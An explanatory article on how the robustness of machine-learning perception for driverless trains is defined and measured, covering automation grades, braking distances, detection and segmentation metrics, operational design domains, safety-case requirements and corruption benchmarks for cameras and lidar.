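# Robustness of machine-learning perception in driverless trains and other safety-critical transport, and how it is measured

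## What must a driverless train's perception system do, and how is its output scored?

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to maintain its performance when conditions change. On a driverless train, the model is part of the perception system, the sensors and software that turn data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the track and nearby objects. The software is usually a neural network, a program whose numerical parameters are learned from labelled example images rather than set by a programmer. Fog, low sun or a dirty lens can make the network's output worse, and engineers who want to let it control a train's brakes need to measure by how much. They start with the ordinary scores for perception, which can be interpreted only in light of what the system has to do on the railway.

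### Grades of Automation

Railways describe automation using five Grades of Automation (GoA) from IEC 62267, an international standard for urban railways. The grades divide the tasks of running a train between staff and technical systems. The table below combines the standard's list of tasks, taken from *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024) by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, with plainer descriptions from *Safe.trAIn*. The latter is an account by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS of a project on AI for regional trains.

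| Grade | Who drives | Who prevents collisions with obstacles and people |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver, on sight | Driver |
| GoA 1 | Driver, while a technical system partly supervises the speed | Driver |
| GoA 2 | System between start and stop; the driver starts the train and works the doors | Driver |
| GoA 3 | System; an attendant on board works the doors and can take over | System |
| GoA 4 | System; no staff on board, but a control centre can intervene | System |

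The step from GoA 2 to GoA 3 matters most for perception, because up to GoA 2 a person in the cab watches the line, however much of the driving is automated.

The first automated metro line opened in 1981. UITP, the international public transport association, counted 2,279 km of GoA 4 lines in sixty urban areas at the end of 2023, or 11% of the world's metro length (*Global Metro Figures 2024*, 2025). These lines can do without long-range obstacle detection because they are built to keep people and objects off the track. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) note in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* that restricted access and platform doors let a metro's control system safely assume that the line is clear.

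An ordinary main line has level crossings and open platforms, and people, large animals and fallen trees can get onto it between stations. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, argues that fencing it off and fitting it with metro-style trackside equipment would not be economically justifiable. The train therefore needs onboard equipment to detect what is ahead. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, conclude that driverless metros are too different to serve as the safety reference for trains on open track, except for selected objectives.

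Work on open lines is at the demonstration stage. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, reports automated driving with obstacle detection on a 24-km open test line in the Czech Republic. In Germany, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) describes a Siemens train that runs without a driver from its siding to a platform at a test centre, at no more than 40 km/h. A second train, on the Stuttgart suburban network, carried an object detection system in shadow mode, in which the software monitored the line but did not control the train. In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, the company's head of rail infrastructure calls this proof that fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible. The driverless runs support a narrower claim, because they took place at low speed on the company's own test track.

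### From camera image to brake

Suppose a train's forward-facing camera shows a person standing near the rails a few hundred metres ahead, just beyond a fork in the line. The software has to work out several things before the train can react sensibly.

The perception system must find the rails. One common method is semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of the image to a class such as "rail", "vegetation" or "background". The resulting map is called a mask. Another method describes each rail as a polyline, a chain of short straight lines.

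Several tracks may be visible, so the system has to identify the one its train will follow. At a fork, it needs to know which way the points are set. Tagiew notes that if the signalling system does not supply that information, the software has to extract it from the image. The software then constructs a region of interest around the predicted path, a three-dimensional tube as wide and high as the space that must stay clear for the train to pass. The danger zone for pedestrians is wider than the tube, and it widens with speed because a moving train drags air along with it.

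A second network detects objects and outputs, for each one, a bounding box (an upright rectangle around the object), a class such as "person" or "road vehicle", and a confidence between 0 and 1. *RailSafeNet* (Valach and Gruber, 2025) describes a system for trams, also called RailSafeNet, that runs segmentation and object detection in parallel and independently of each other. Hand-written rules then combine the two outputs to estimate how far each object is from the track. The rules have no other source of information, so if the segmentation network misplaces the rails, a correctly detected person can still be wrongly classed as safe or in danger.

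The system must also estimate an object's distance along the track accurately. On a curve, a small error in that distance can wrongly place the object inside or outside the tube, so the train may brake for a harmless tree beside the line. The AutomatedTrain system guards against some of these mistakes by comparing its detections with a digital map that shows where fixed equipment such as masts and signals should be.

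In the last step, the AutomatedTrain software chooses between sounding the horn, applying the brakes and informing the control centre. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French railway safety authority, gives a simplified set of rules for this kind of decision. The train makes an emergency stop if the network reports a human, an animal, a tree or a rock, speeds up to the permitted maximum if it reports smoke, and changes nothing if it reports no obstacle. Under these rules, mistaking a tree for a rock makes no difference, but mistaking a person for smoke would be disastrous because the train would speed up instead of stopping.

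### How far ahead a train must see

A train that slows at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so the braking distance is

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

Tagiew considers a train travelling at 130 km/h towards a stranded car, with an emergency deceleration of 1 m/s². The train needs 652 m and 36 seconds to stop. If the system detects the car from further away than that, emergency braking can prevent the collision. If it detects the car at 400 m, the train would hit it at about 81 km/h.

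The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the brakes act at full strength immediately. Each second of delay in the software or the brakes adds 36 m at this speed, and slippery rails add more.

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so perception is much easier for slow trains. At 40 km/h and the same deceleration, the train stops in 62 m, less than a tenth of the distance at 130 km/h. This is one reason the German demonstration does not establish whether perception is adequate at line speeds. The Office of Rail and Road therefore asks that a GoA 4 train's obstacle detection look further ahead as speed increases, so far as is reasonably practicable.

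The problem is milder for road vehicles. According to Tagiew, rail vehicles need roughly five times the braking distance of road vehicles. A car can also swerve, whereas a train can only brake and sound its horn. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) makes the same comparison and adds that road datasets seldom contain railway hazards such as fallen trees and rocks. A detector built for cars is therefore likely to have too short a range for a train and to miss hazards it has not learned to recognise.

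Distant objects are hard to detect because they are tiny in the image. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) reports one quick test of a standard detector trained on OSDaR23, a public German railway dataset. The detector produced no valid detections on British images of green lineside signals, taken from 400 m away with a high-resolution camera. At 200 to 400 m, small, low-contrast targets fill only a handful of pixels. The test used signals rather than people, and a dataset designed for other tasks, but the same geometry applies to any small object.

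### Scoring an object detector

Developers score a detector by running it on test images and comparing its output with the ground truth, the boxes that human annotators drew. A predicted box almost never fits the true one exactly, so developers need a rule for what counts as a match. The usual rule uses Intersection over Union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect fit.

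For example, suppose a person's true box is 20 pixels wide and 50 high, an area of 1,000 pixels. The detector predicts a box of the same size but 5 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 15 × 50 = 750 pixels and together cover 1,000 + 1,000 − 750 = 1,250, so the IoU is 750 / 1,250 = 0.6. With the common threshold of 0.5, the prediction is a true positive. With a threshold of 0.75, it would be a false positive (a detection with no matching object), and the person would count as a false negative (an object the detector missed).

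Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN), where FN is the number of false negatives. Thomas and Conrad list three typical safety goals for train perception. Recognising dangerous objects and recognising people in the train's way call for high recall, while avoiding unjustified emergency braking calls for high precision.

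Both ratios depend on the minimum confidence required to act on a detection. For example, on a test set containing four people, a detector might produce five boxes with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The first, second and fourth boxes contain people, the third contains a post and the fifth contains a shadow. The detector misses one person.

| Lowest confidence accepted | True positives | False positives | People missed | Precision | Recall |
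|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) summarizes the results at all such thresholds in one number, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. In the example, each person found adds a quarter to the recall. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first person, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the third. The fourth person contributes nothing, so AP = ¼ × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0), or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over several object classes, and often over several IoU thresholds too.

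Detectors score lower on railway images than a newcomer might expect. Bätz and colleagues tested detectors on 500 railway images with seven classes of object. The best, DINO-DETR, reached an AP of 71.2 out of 100 for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5 after extra training on railway images, compared with 54.5 without it. For the masts that carry the overhead wires, the extra training raised its AP from zero to 51.7. The retrained network's mAP, averaged over all classes and over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 39.6 on easy objects and 20.8 on hard ones, where difficulty depends on how small an object is and how much of it is hidden. Much of the loss comes from the strict thresholds, at which a box that is slightly off counts as a miss, so an mAP of 39.6 does not mean that the network found 39.6% of the objects.

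### Scoring masks and rails

For a segmentation mask, the same formula applies to pixels. Suppose 1,000 of an image's 10,000 pixels show rails, and the network marks 900 pixels as rail, 800 of them correctly. The IoU for the rail class is 800 / (1,000 + 900 − 800), or 0.73. For the background, the network and the annotators agree on 8,900 of the 9,200 pixels that either labels as background, which gives 0.97. The mean IoU over both classes is 0.85.

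The network in this example labels 97% of all pixels correctly. Because most of the image is background, a network that found no rail at all would still label 90% correctly, but its IoU for rails would be zero. Developers therefore prefer IoU to plain accuracy, and the IoU for a single class is more informative than the mean.

A model can have a high IoU over whole images and still do badly in one part of them. Bätz and colleagues trained the segmentation network DeepLabV3+ on an older railway dataset. Its IoU for vegetation was 84.7 out of 100 over whole images but 16.7 in the strip between a track's two rails, where plants matter most. Part of the drop occurred because the older dataset did not label plants on the track as vegetation. Training on images in which those plants were labelled raised the IoU in the strip to 60.3, and the IoU over whole images rose less, to 90.0.

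Rails drawn as polylines need a different measure because a thin line has hardly any area to overlap. Bätz and colleagues use two measures, ChamferAP and LineAP, the second of which they introduce. ChamferAP samples points along a predicted rail and a true rail, measures how close the two sets of points lie, and accepts or rejects the predicted rail as a whole. LineAP cuts both rails into short segments and matches these one by one. Two segments match if their directions differ by less than 10 degrees and the distance between them is less than a set fraction of the track width. A threshold of a tenth of the track width is about 158 mm on the ground at any distance from the camera.

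Which network scores best depends on the measure. YOLinO had the highest LineAP, at 59.2 against 55.9 for CLRNet, but CLRNet had a ChamferAP of 34.9 against YOLinO's 21.5. YOLinO places short pieces of rail accurately but often fails to join them into complete rails. A system that has to tell its own track from the one beside it needs complete rails, so YOLinO's higher LineAP would be the wrong reason to choose it for that task. Tagiew criticises IoU and AP more generally because they rate single images, while a train approaching an obstacle collects a sequence of them.

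### The operational design domain and the safety case

These scores hold only for conditions like those in the test images. Engineers therefore specify the conditions they design a system for, called its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD might cover a regional line at up to 120 km/h, by day and night and in rain, but exclude dense fog. Fraunhofer IKS led work on DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification for railway ODDs that counts every entity relevant to the AI system among the operating conditions. Boucault and colleagues propose a similar "area of use", with limits on speed, light and weather, and want proof that the train will not operate outside them.

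That proof belongs in the safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a broad claim, such as that the train will stop for people on the line, and breaks this down into smaller claims until test results or other evidence can support each one. The safe.trAIn project diagrammed its argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which was designed for this purpose. Thomas and Conrad recommend writing the safety case while the system is still in development, so that developers can change the design in response to gaps in the argument. Boucault and colleagues explain that European authorities approve a whole vehicle, never a neural network on its own. A detector's AP is therefore one piece of evidence in the argument, about one component.

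## What does it mean for a perception model to lack robustness?

A safety case for a driverless train must state how the perception system will perform in rain, in low sun or with a dirty lens. Calling the system "robust" is not enough, because the word has no settled meaning in machine learning. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the field, calls the notion "ill-defined". *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) notes that in computer vision alone, researchers have used the word for anything from a good score on unseen test images to resistance against deliberate attacks.

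### What the definitions leave open

The most general definition comes from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, which calls an AI system robust if it keeps the level of performance its developers intended "under any circumstances". *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition as the starting point for work on a driverless regional train.

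No test can establish that a perception model works in every circumstance, because testers cannot list them all. Even if they could, every system would fail in some of them. When wet snow covers the lens, for example, the camera image contains no rails for a network to find. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue more generally that it makes little sense to demand robustness in all conditions. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method does well on every possible problem. Where the data are too ambiguous for any network, another part of the system has to change. IFA's *Robustness assessment of deep neural networks*, a handout from the German accident insurers' research institute, suggests installing additional sensors.

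The definition also doesn't specify how to measure performance. In the same vocabulary, ISO/IEC (2022) defines performance as a "measurable result", which could mean precision, recall or IoU. A detector that reports only the nearest people in fog might keep a precision of 0.95 while its recall falls from 0.90 to 0.50. It would count as robust if judged by precision, even though it now misses half the people on the line.

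Taken literally, the definition permits no loss of performance. A track detector whose IoU falls from 0.90 to 0.89 in drizzle would lack robustness, though the train would probably drive no differently. A testable definition therefore has to state the conditions, the performance measure and the permitted loss.

ISO and the IEC address the robustness of neural networks in a separate series, 24029. The first part, an overview (ISO/IEC, 2021), keeps the phrase "any circumstances" and explicitly allows these to include hardware failure. For statistical testing, however, it describes a robustness property as one or more thresholds that a set of metrics must meet on some test data. The second part (ISO/IEC, 2023) calls robustness "inseparable from the domain", the set of possible inputs, which engineers describe by attributes of the environment. One example is a face-capture system whose domain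 includes only faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels. For a train, the attributes could include a person's height in pixels and the intensity of rain.

In a draft of the third part, ISO/IEC (2025) requires developers to set the thresholds before the test. Otherwise they could look at the results and pick a threshold that the model happens to meet. The draft also distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. If a line's ODD includes rain but excludes dense fog, the network has to perform well in rain. Its behaviour in dense fog is still worth measuring, because fog can form while the train is under way. The network need not find the rails in dense fog if the software recognises that visibility is too poor and hands control to an operator. Testers would then measure how accurately the software recognises this.

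Freiesleben and Grote, who are philosophers of science, set out the same ingredients formally. In their account, robustness relates a target, which should stay stable, to a modifier, which changes. The modifier changes within a stated domain, and the target may move only within a stated tolerance. If *T* is the target's original value and *Tₘ* its value when the modifier takes the value *m*, the target is robust if

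*d*(*T*, *Tₘ*) ≤ *α* for every *m* in the domain

where *d* measures the difference between two values and *α* is the tolerance. A railway version might use recall for people within 400 m as the target, rainfall as the modifier, 0 to 10 mm an hour as the domain and 0.03 as the tolerance. The network is then robust if its recall changes by no more than 0.03 at any rainfall up to 10 mm an hour.

Schnitzer and colleagues' shorter working definition of lack of robustness is "insufficient performance of AI-based systems under adverse conditions". "Insufficient" implies testing a model against a fixed minimum, whereas Freiesleben and Grote compare a model's performance with its own starting point.

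Suppose one track detector has an IoU of 0.90 in clear weather and 0.80 in fog, and another has 0.76 and 0.74. A rule that allows a drop in IoU of at most 0.05 would pass only the second, although it finds the track less well in both conditions, while a rule that requires at least 0.78 in fog would pass only the first. The fixed minimum is the better rule for a train, because the train's reaction in fog depends on what the network finds there, however well it did in clear weather. Developers can still use the size of the drop to see how much of the error is due to the fog.

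### How robustness differs from accuracy, generalisation and reliability

A model can be accurate on ordinary data, collected under typical conditions, and still lack robustness. For example, a track detector might reach an IoU of 0.92 on clear daytime images but only 0.40 when low sun shines into the camera. Conversely, a detector that misses half of all people at 300 m, in both sunshine and rain, is robust in the relative sense but useless on a train. Freiesleben and Grote therefore consider robustness analysis meaningful only for a model that already performs well enough under its training conditions.

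Generalisation usually means good performance on new data of the same kind as the training data. Suppose developers collect images from a train running on one line over a summer, use some to train a network and hold back the rest for testing. If the network does well on the training images and badly on the others, it has failed to generalise, and may have memorised details of individual pictures instead of learning what rails look like. If it does well on both sets and fails in the first snow, it generalises but lacks robustness.

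Some researchers also use the term "out-of-distribution generalisation", meaning good performance on new kinds of data, which is close to robustness. Freiesleben and Grote prefer to distinguish the two because, they argue, the term does not specify which new data the model should handle or how large a loss is acceptable.

A document from BIS, India's standards body, uses the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of reliability, "consistent intended behaviour and results", and measures it by failure-free operation over a specified period. A perception computer that crashes once a month in fine weather is unreliable, even if its network works well in fog. If the computer runs for a year without a fault but its network fails to detect people whenever there is fog, the system lacks robustness.

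The standards differ on how robustness relates to reliability. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, treats robustness as one part of reliability. The 2021 overview includes hardware failure in its account of robustness, so a crashed computer would also count as a robustness problem. A safety case that uses both terms has to define them.

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the safe.trAIn project's numbered list of AI safety concerns, in which lack of robustness is number 17. The project listed hardware issues (5) separately, along with over- and underfitting (14), which cause poor generalisation. It also separated out unreliability in corner cases (16), which are unusual situations within the ODD, such as a person lying under a blanket between the rails. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft, by contrast, counts rare events inside the domain as a matter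 of robustness.

Zeller and Schnitzer write that existing methods can show that lack of robustness is sufficiently under control, but that the project could not show the same for corner cases. Under the wider definition in the draft, the robustness problem would still be partly unsolved.

### From a general concern to requirements

Schnitzer and colleagues at Siemens, the Technical University of Munich and Fraunhofer IKS call their method the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. An AI safety concern is a property specific to AI that may reduce a system's safety. They use the method to collect evidence that each concern is absent.

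AI, railway and safety experts first list the concerns that apply to the system, then break each one down into goals specific enough to measure. Lack of robustness, for example, is a concern for almost every AI system, but fog matters for a regional train and hardly at all for a vehicle inside a factory. For each goal, the experts write a requirement that evidence can show to be met or not met. It may be a metric with a threshold, or a statement like "at least *n* independent experts have approved the choice of model". Developers then test the model, and if it misses a requirement, they improve it and test again. Developers who keep testing on the same images may end up tuning the model to them. A final test on fresh images would guard against that.

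The worked example covers one component, the track detector, a segmentation network. The team divides the detector's possible lack of robustness into three parts.

| Part of the concern | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attacks | Experts in safety, AI and railways approve an argument that robustness against attacks is unnecessary | A written argument |
| Natural variation | *PI*(*Dᵢ*) ≥ *vᵢ* for every condition *i* in the ODD | A test score for each condition |
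| Unknown weaknesses | *PI*(*D*cf) ≥ *v*cf | A test score on examples from a search for weaknesses |

The first requirement involves no testing, because the project's risk analysis rated such attacks as very unlikely. In the second, *PI* is a performance indicator, in this case mean IoU. *Dᵢ* is a dataset that represents condition *i*, such as images with fog, and *vᵢ* is the minimum score, which experts set beforehand based on how likely and how severe the condition is. The formula requires performance on each dataset to reach the minimum for that condition. It therefore specifies the conditions, the measure and the limit on the loss, all of which the phrase "under any circumstances" leaves open.

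### The six groups of conditions

Schnitzer and colleagues derive six groups of relevant conditions from the ODD. The table adds a railway example of each, with invented thresholds and scores to show how the requirement works.

| Group | Railway example | Minimum mean IoU | Measured mean IoU | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Grainy images at dusk | 0.80 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Adverse lighting | Low sun, or the exit of a tunnel | 0.80 | 0.84 | Yes |
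| Dirt, droplets or lens defects | Brake dust on the lens | 0.75 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Adverse weather | Fog or heavy rain | 0.80 | 0.71 | No |
| Partial occlusion | A bush that hides part of a curve | 0.70 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Geometric change | A camera that has slipped in its mount | 0.80 | 0.88 | Yes |

The detector's average score is 0.81 and the average threshold is 0.78, so it would pass a requirement on averages. It fails the actual requirement because its weather score is below the threshold for weather. The requirement must hold "for every *i*", so a good result on dirty lenses cannot make up for a bad one in fog.

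The same averaging problem can occur within a group. If most of the weather images show light rain and only a few show fog, the detector can reach 0.80 for weather and still fail to detect the track in fog. Developers can prevent this by dividing the conditions more finely, which makes the requirement stricter. For example, they can give fog its own dataset and threshold, and preferably one of each for several levels of visibility.

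A network that tolerates rain, darkness and a dirty lens separately may fail when all three occur together, as they can on an ordinary November evening. Six groups of conditions already give 15 possible pairs. A combination can count as a condition in the formula, but the six groups contain only single conditions. The ISO/IEC draft calls for testing each disturbance on its own where possible, and for further tests of "meaningful combinations".

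The correct output also depends on the condition. Noise or dust should leave the mask unchanged, but if the camera slips and the image shifts by ten pixels, the correct mask shifts by ten pixels too. Testers then have to shift the ground truth to match.

Real recordings of all these conditions are scarce, so Schnitzer and colleagues propose altering existing images, for instance by changing their brightness and contrast to imitate different light. They warn that the datasets being compared should match in every other respect, including the objects on the track. If the fog images came mostly from straight track and the clear images from busy junctions, the difference in scores would partly reflect the track layout. Comparing the same images before and after alteration avoids this problem.

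Altered images may not resemble real bad weather, and Schnitzer and colleagues require developers to justify using them. Zeller and Schnitzer report that safe.trAIn could not demonstrate the absence of problems with synthetic data, number 12 on the project's list. Robustness tests on altered images share this unresolved problem, so the project's favourable verdict on robustness is weaker than it first appears.

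### The search for unknown weaknesses

A detector could pass all six tests and still fail in a condition that nobody thought to include. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore want developers to search for new conditions that reduce performance, which they call counterfactual analysis, but they don't specify how to do it. In machine learning, a counterfactual example is usually an input with one feature changed to see how the output would differ.

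For the track detector, the developers might start with an image in which the network finds the track correctly, then produce versions with rusty rails, with weeds between the sleepers and with a concrete slab in place of the gravel, leaving the rest of each image unchanged. If the IoU stays near 0.90 in the first two and falls to 0.50 on concrete, the network has probably learned to rely on gravel. The six groups would not have revealed this weakness, because they cover the sensor, the light, the weather and the view, but not the appearance of the track itself. The developers can now add concrete track to the list, with its own images and threshold, and retrain the network.

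The third requirement in the table is harder to interpret than the second because it sets one threshold for the whole dataset from the search, and the score's meaning depends on which examples developers include. If they keep only the images on which the network failed, the score is necessarily low. If they keep every altered image they tried, many harmless changes can hide a serious one. Treating each discovered weakness as a separate condition, as in the second requirement, would avoid both problems.

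Also, a good score would show only that this search, with these alterations, found no unknown weaknesses, while the goal is to show that there are none.

The ISO/IEC draft describes two ways to identify conditions that might disturb a model. The top-down approach starts from the intended domain and divides it into factors such as weather and lighting. The six groups are a top-down list. The bottom-up approach starts from disturbances in real data, which could come from trains that run the software in shadow mode, like the one on the Stuttgart network. Their recordings may contain a condition that no developer would have simulated, but only if it occurs during the trial.

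### Why nobody can show that the list is complete

Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to claim that their list of conditions is complete. The ODD may omit something that happens on the line, or the team may overlook a condition when deriving the list from the ODD. The list of AI safety concerns may also have gaps, and Zeller and Schnitzer recommend extending it whenever a project uncovers a new concern. ISO and the IEC state in their draft that nobody can draw up an exhaustive list of ways to specify the circumstances, because these depend largely on the use case.

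Schnitzer and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that any safety argument that works down from general goals faces this difficulty. Zeller and Schnitzer similarly compare lists of AI concerns with established methods of identifying hazards. The comparison is fair for the lists themselves, since engineers also cannot prove that they have thought of every hazard to a conventional train.

An omission is harder to notice with a neural network, though. Engineers can read a hand-written program to see which inputs influence a decision, but a network's learned parameters do not readily show that its output depends on gravel. The dependence may stay hidden until a train reaches a stretch of concrete track.

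Schnitzer and colleagues do not claim that their metrics are enough to rule out a lack of robustness, and they note that the method does not estimate the probability that a system causes harm. Meeting the requirements supports only the claim that a detector reaches its minimum scores on data for the listed conditions. The safety case has to address other conditions in other ways, such as having the train slow down when the software detects surroundings unlike its training data.

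## How is robustness to weather, poor light and sensor faults calculated?

Developers usually check a requirement such as a minimum IoU in fog by adding artificial fog to clear images that are already labelled. This kind of alteration is called a corruption, and a corruption benchmark is a fixed set of corruptions with a rule for combining a model's scores on them. Calculating these scores does not establish how well they predict performance in real bad weather.

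### The steps of a corruption benchmark

Most benchmarks follow a pattern set by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They tested networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, in four steps:

1. Score the network on the original, "clean" test images.
2. Make altered copies of the test images, one set for each corruption at each severity (strength).
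3. Score the network on every set, using the original labels.
4. Combine the scores into one number.

Hendrycks and Dietterich used 15 corruptions at five severities, which makes 75 tests plus the clean one. The corruptions include sensor noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog and image compression. They discourage training on these corruptions because they want to measure how a network performs under disturbances that are new to it. A railway company has good reason to train its network on fog, but the fog score then gives little indication of how the network would perform under disturbances nobody foresaw.

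Their fog is a random cloud pattern laid over the picture, regardless of how far away things are. Other researchers use a physical model, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, apply to aerial photographs. It gives each pixel the colour

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*)

where *J* is the colour in clear air, *A* is the colour of the fog and *t* is the share of light that gets through. In even fog, *t* = e^(−*βd*), where *d* is the distance to the object and *β* describes how dense the fog is. If *β* is 0.01 per metre, 61% of the light from an object 50 m away reaches the camera, but only 2% of the light from an object 400 m away. Fog that is a moderate test for a car can therefore leave a train's camera with almost nothing to detect at the distances that matter for braking.

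Some corruptions are harder than others at the same nominal severity. To allow for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of a baseline, the older classifier AlexNet. If *E*(*c*, *s*) is the network's error rate under corruption *c* at severity *s*, and *B*(*c*, *s*) is the baseline's, the corruption error is

CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*c*, *s*) / Σₛ *B*(*c*, *s*)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over all corruptions. Lower is better, and the baseline itself scores 100%.

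As an invented example, suppose a network misclassifies 44, 52, 60, 68 and 76% of images at five severities of fog, while the baseline misclassifies 64, 72, 80, 88 and 96%. The sums are 300 and 400, so the CE for fog is 75%. If the clean error rates are 24% and 44%, however, the network is 20 points better than the baseline with or without fog. The relative corruption error subtracts the clean error rates, *E*₀ and *B*₀, before dividing:

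relative CE(*c*) = Σₛ [*E*(*c*, *s*) − *E*₀] / Σₛ [*B*(*c*, *s*) − *B*₀]

In the example this is 180 / 180, or 100%, because fog adds as many errors to one network as to the other.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found something similar in real networks. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, compared with 43.5% for the older AlexNet, and its mCE was 76.7%. But relative corruption error did not improve from AlexNet to the ResNet family. The newer networks did better on corrupted images because they were more accurate in general.

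### The 2019 benchmark for object detectors

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted the 15 corruptions to detectors. They dropped the baseline and defined two simpler metrics. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average score over all corruptions and severities:

mPC = (1 / *CS*) Σ𝑐 Σₛ *P*(*c*, *s*)

Here *C* is the number of corruptions, *S* is the number of severities and *P*(*c*, *s*) is the detector's AP in one test. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides this average by the clean score *P*₀:

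rPC = mPC / *P*₀

They applied the corruptions to PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, and to Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The results below are for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector.

| Dataset | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

The PASCAL scores are higher partly because that dataset uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5, while the other two average over stricter thresholds as well. The rPC column is easier to compare across datasets. The detector kept only a third of its performance on Cityscapes, and Michaelis and colleagues point out that this dataset contains many small objects. Images from a train's forward camera also contain many small objects.

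A larger backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the image, raised rPC on COCO from 50.2% to as much as 56.6%. More elaborate box-drawing stages made almost no difference. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that later stages cannot recover the information if the backbone's features are badly degraded.

They also added copies of the training images repainted in the style of random paintings, so that the network would depend less on texture. On Cityscapes this raised mPC from 12.2 to 17.2 and left clean AP almost unchanged. Training on the repainted images alone gave a higher rPC than training on the mixture (51.5% against 47.4%), but the detector was worse on both corrupted images (mPC of 14.7) and clean ones (AP of 28.5).

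The harm a corruption does is hard to predict from how much it changes the image. Impulse noise, which drastically alters a few pixels, does far more damage than fog, which alters almost every pixel but leaves most outlines in place. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, the heaviest smoke and the heaviest dust reduced image contrast almost equally, but on one dataset a detector found 39% of people in the smoke and 6% in the dust. A given severity level, such as "severity 3", is therefore not equivalent across corruptions.

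Newer detectors have the same general weakness. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four, including YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, on corrupted COCO images, and all four scored steadily lower as the corruption became more severe.

### What later benchmarks changed

The 15 original corruptions leave out rain, darkness and glare, which trains will meet. Researchers working on road vehicles have since added some of the missing conditions. *DRIVE-C* (2026) has 12 corruptions, including rain, glare, low light and an obstructed lens. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a suite of 27 corruptions for 3D detectors and another of 20 that uses the geometry of the scene.

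Lidar needs its own corruptions because it records points in space, not pixels. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates eight disturbances at three severities. Fog, for example, weakens a laser pulse on the way out and back, multiplying its strength by e^(−2*αd*), where *α* is the fog's attenuation coefficient and *d* is the distance to the object. If the fog's own reflection is stronger than the object's weakened echo, the simulation replaces the real point with a false one in the fog. Other corruptions imitate wet ground that returns too little light, dust that blocks some of the beams, and interference from another vehicle's lidar.

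Kong and colleagues tested 34 networks and reported mCE and a resilience rate, which is rPC for one corruption. Networks that scored better on clean data usually had lower corruption errors, but their resilience rates were about the same or lower.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives its snow severities in physical units, as 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 mm of snowfall an hour. This is more useful to a railway than a severity number alone, because engineers can compare the tests with the operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD permits snowfall up to 2 mm an hour, the first two severities fall inside it and the third falls outside.

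*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to cars with six cameras. Besides weather and blur, it simulates hardware faults by switching off two, four or five cameras, or by dropping individual frames at random. On a train with a single forward camera, switching off that camera would remove all camera input.

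They also tested networks that combine cameras with lidar. One of these, BEVFusion, relied heavily on lidar, a weakness that ordinary corruptions might not have revealed. It had an mAP of 0.685 with both sensors and 0.625 with the camera images blacked out. With the cameras working but all lidar points removed except those in a 90-degree wedge ahead, it fell to 0.079. A version trained on cameras alone reached 0.356, so the camera images contained useful information that the combined network had not learned to use without full lidar data. A second sensor on a train is a backup only if the software can work without the first, and developers have to test that separately.

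Some conditions also degrade two sensors at once, as snow does to a camera and a lidar. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark contains no combined corruptions. *MSC-Bench* (2025) corrupts both kinds of sensor at once, but it averages the results in the same way.

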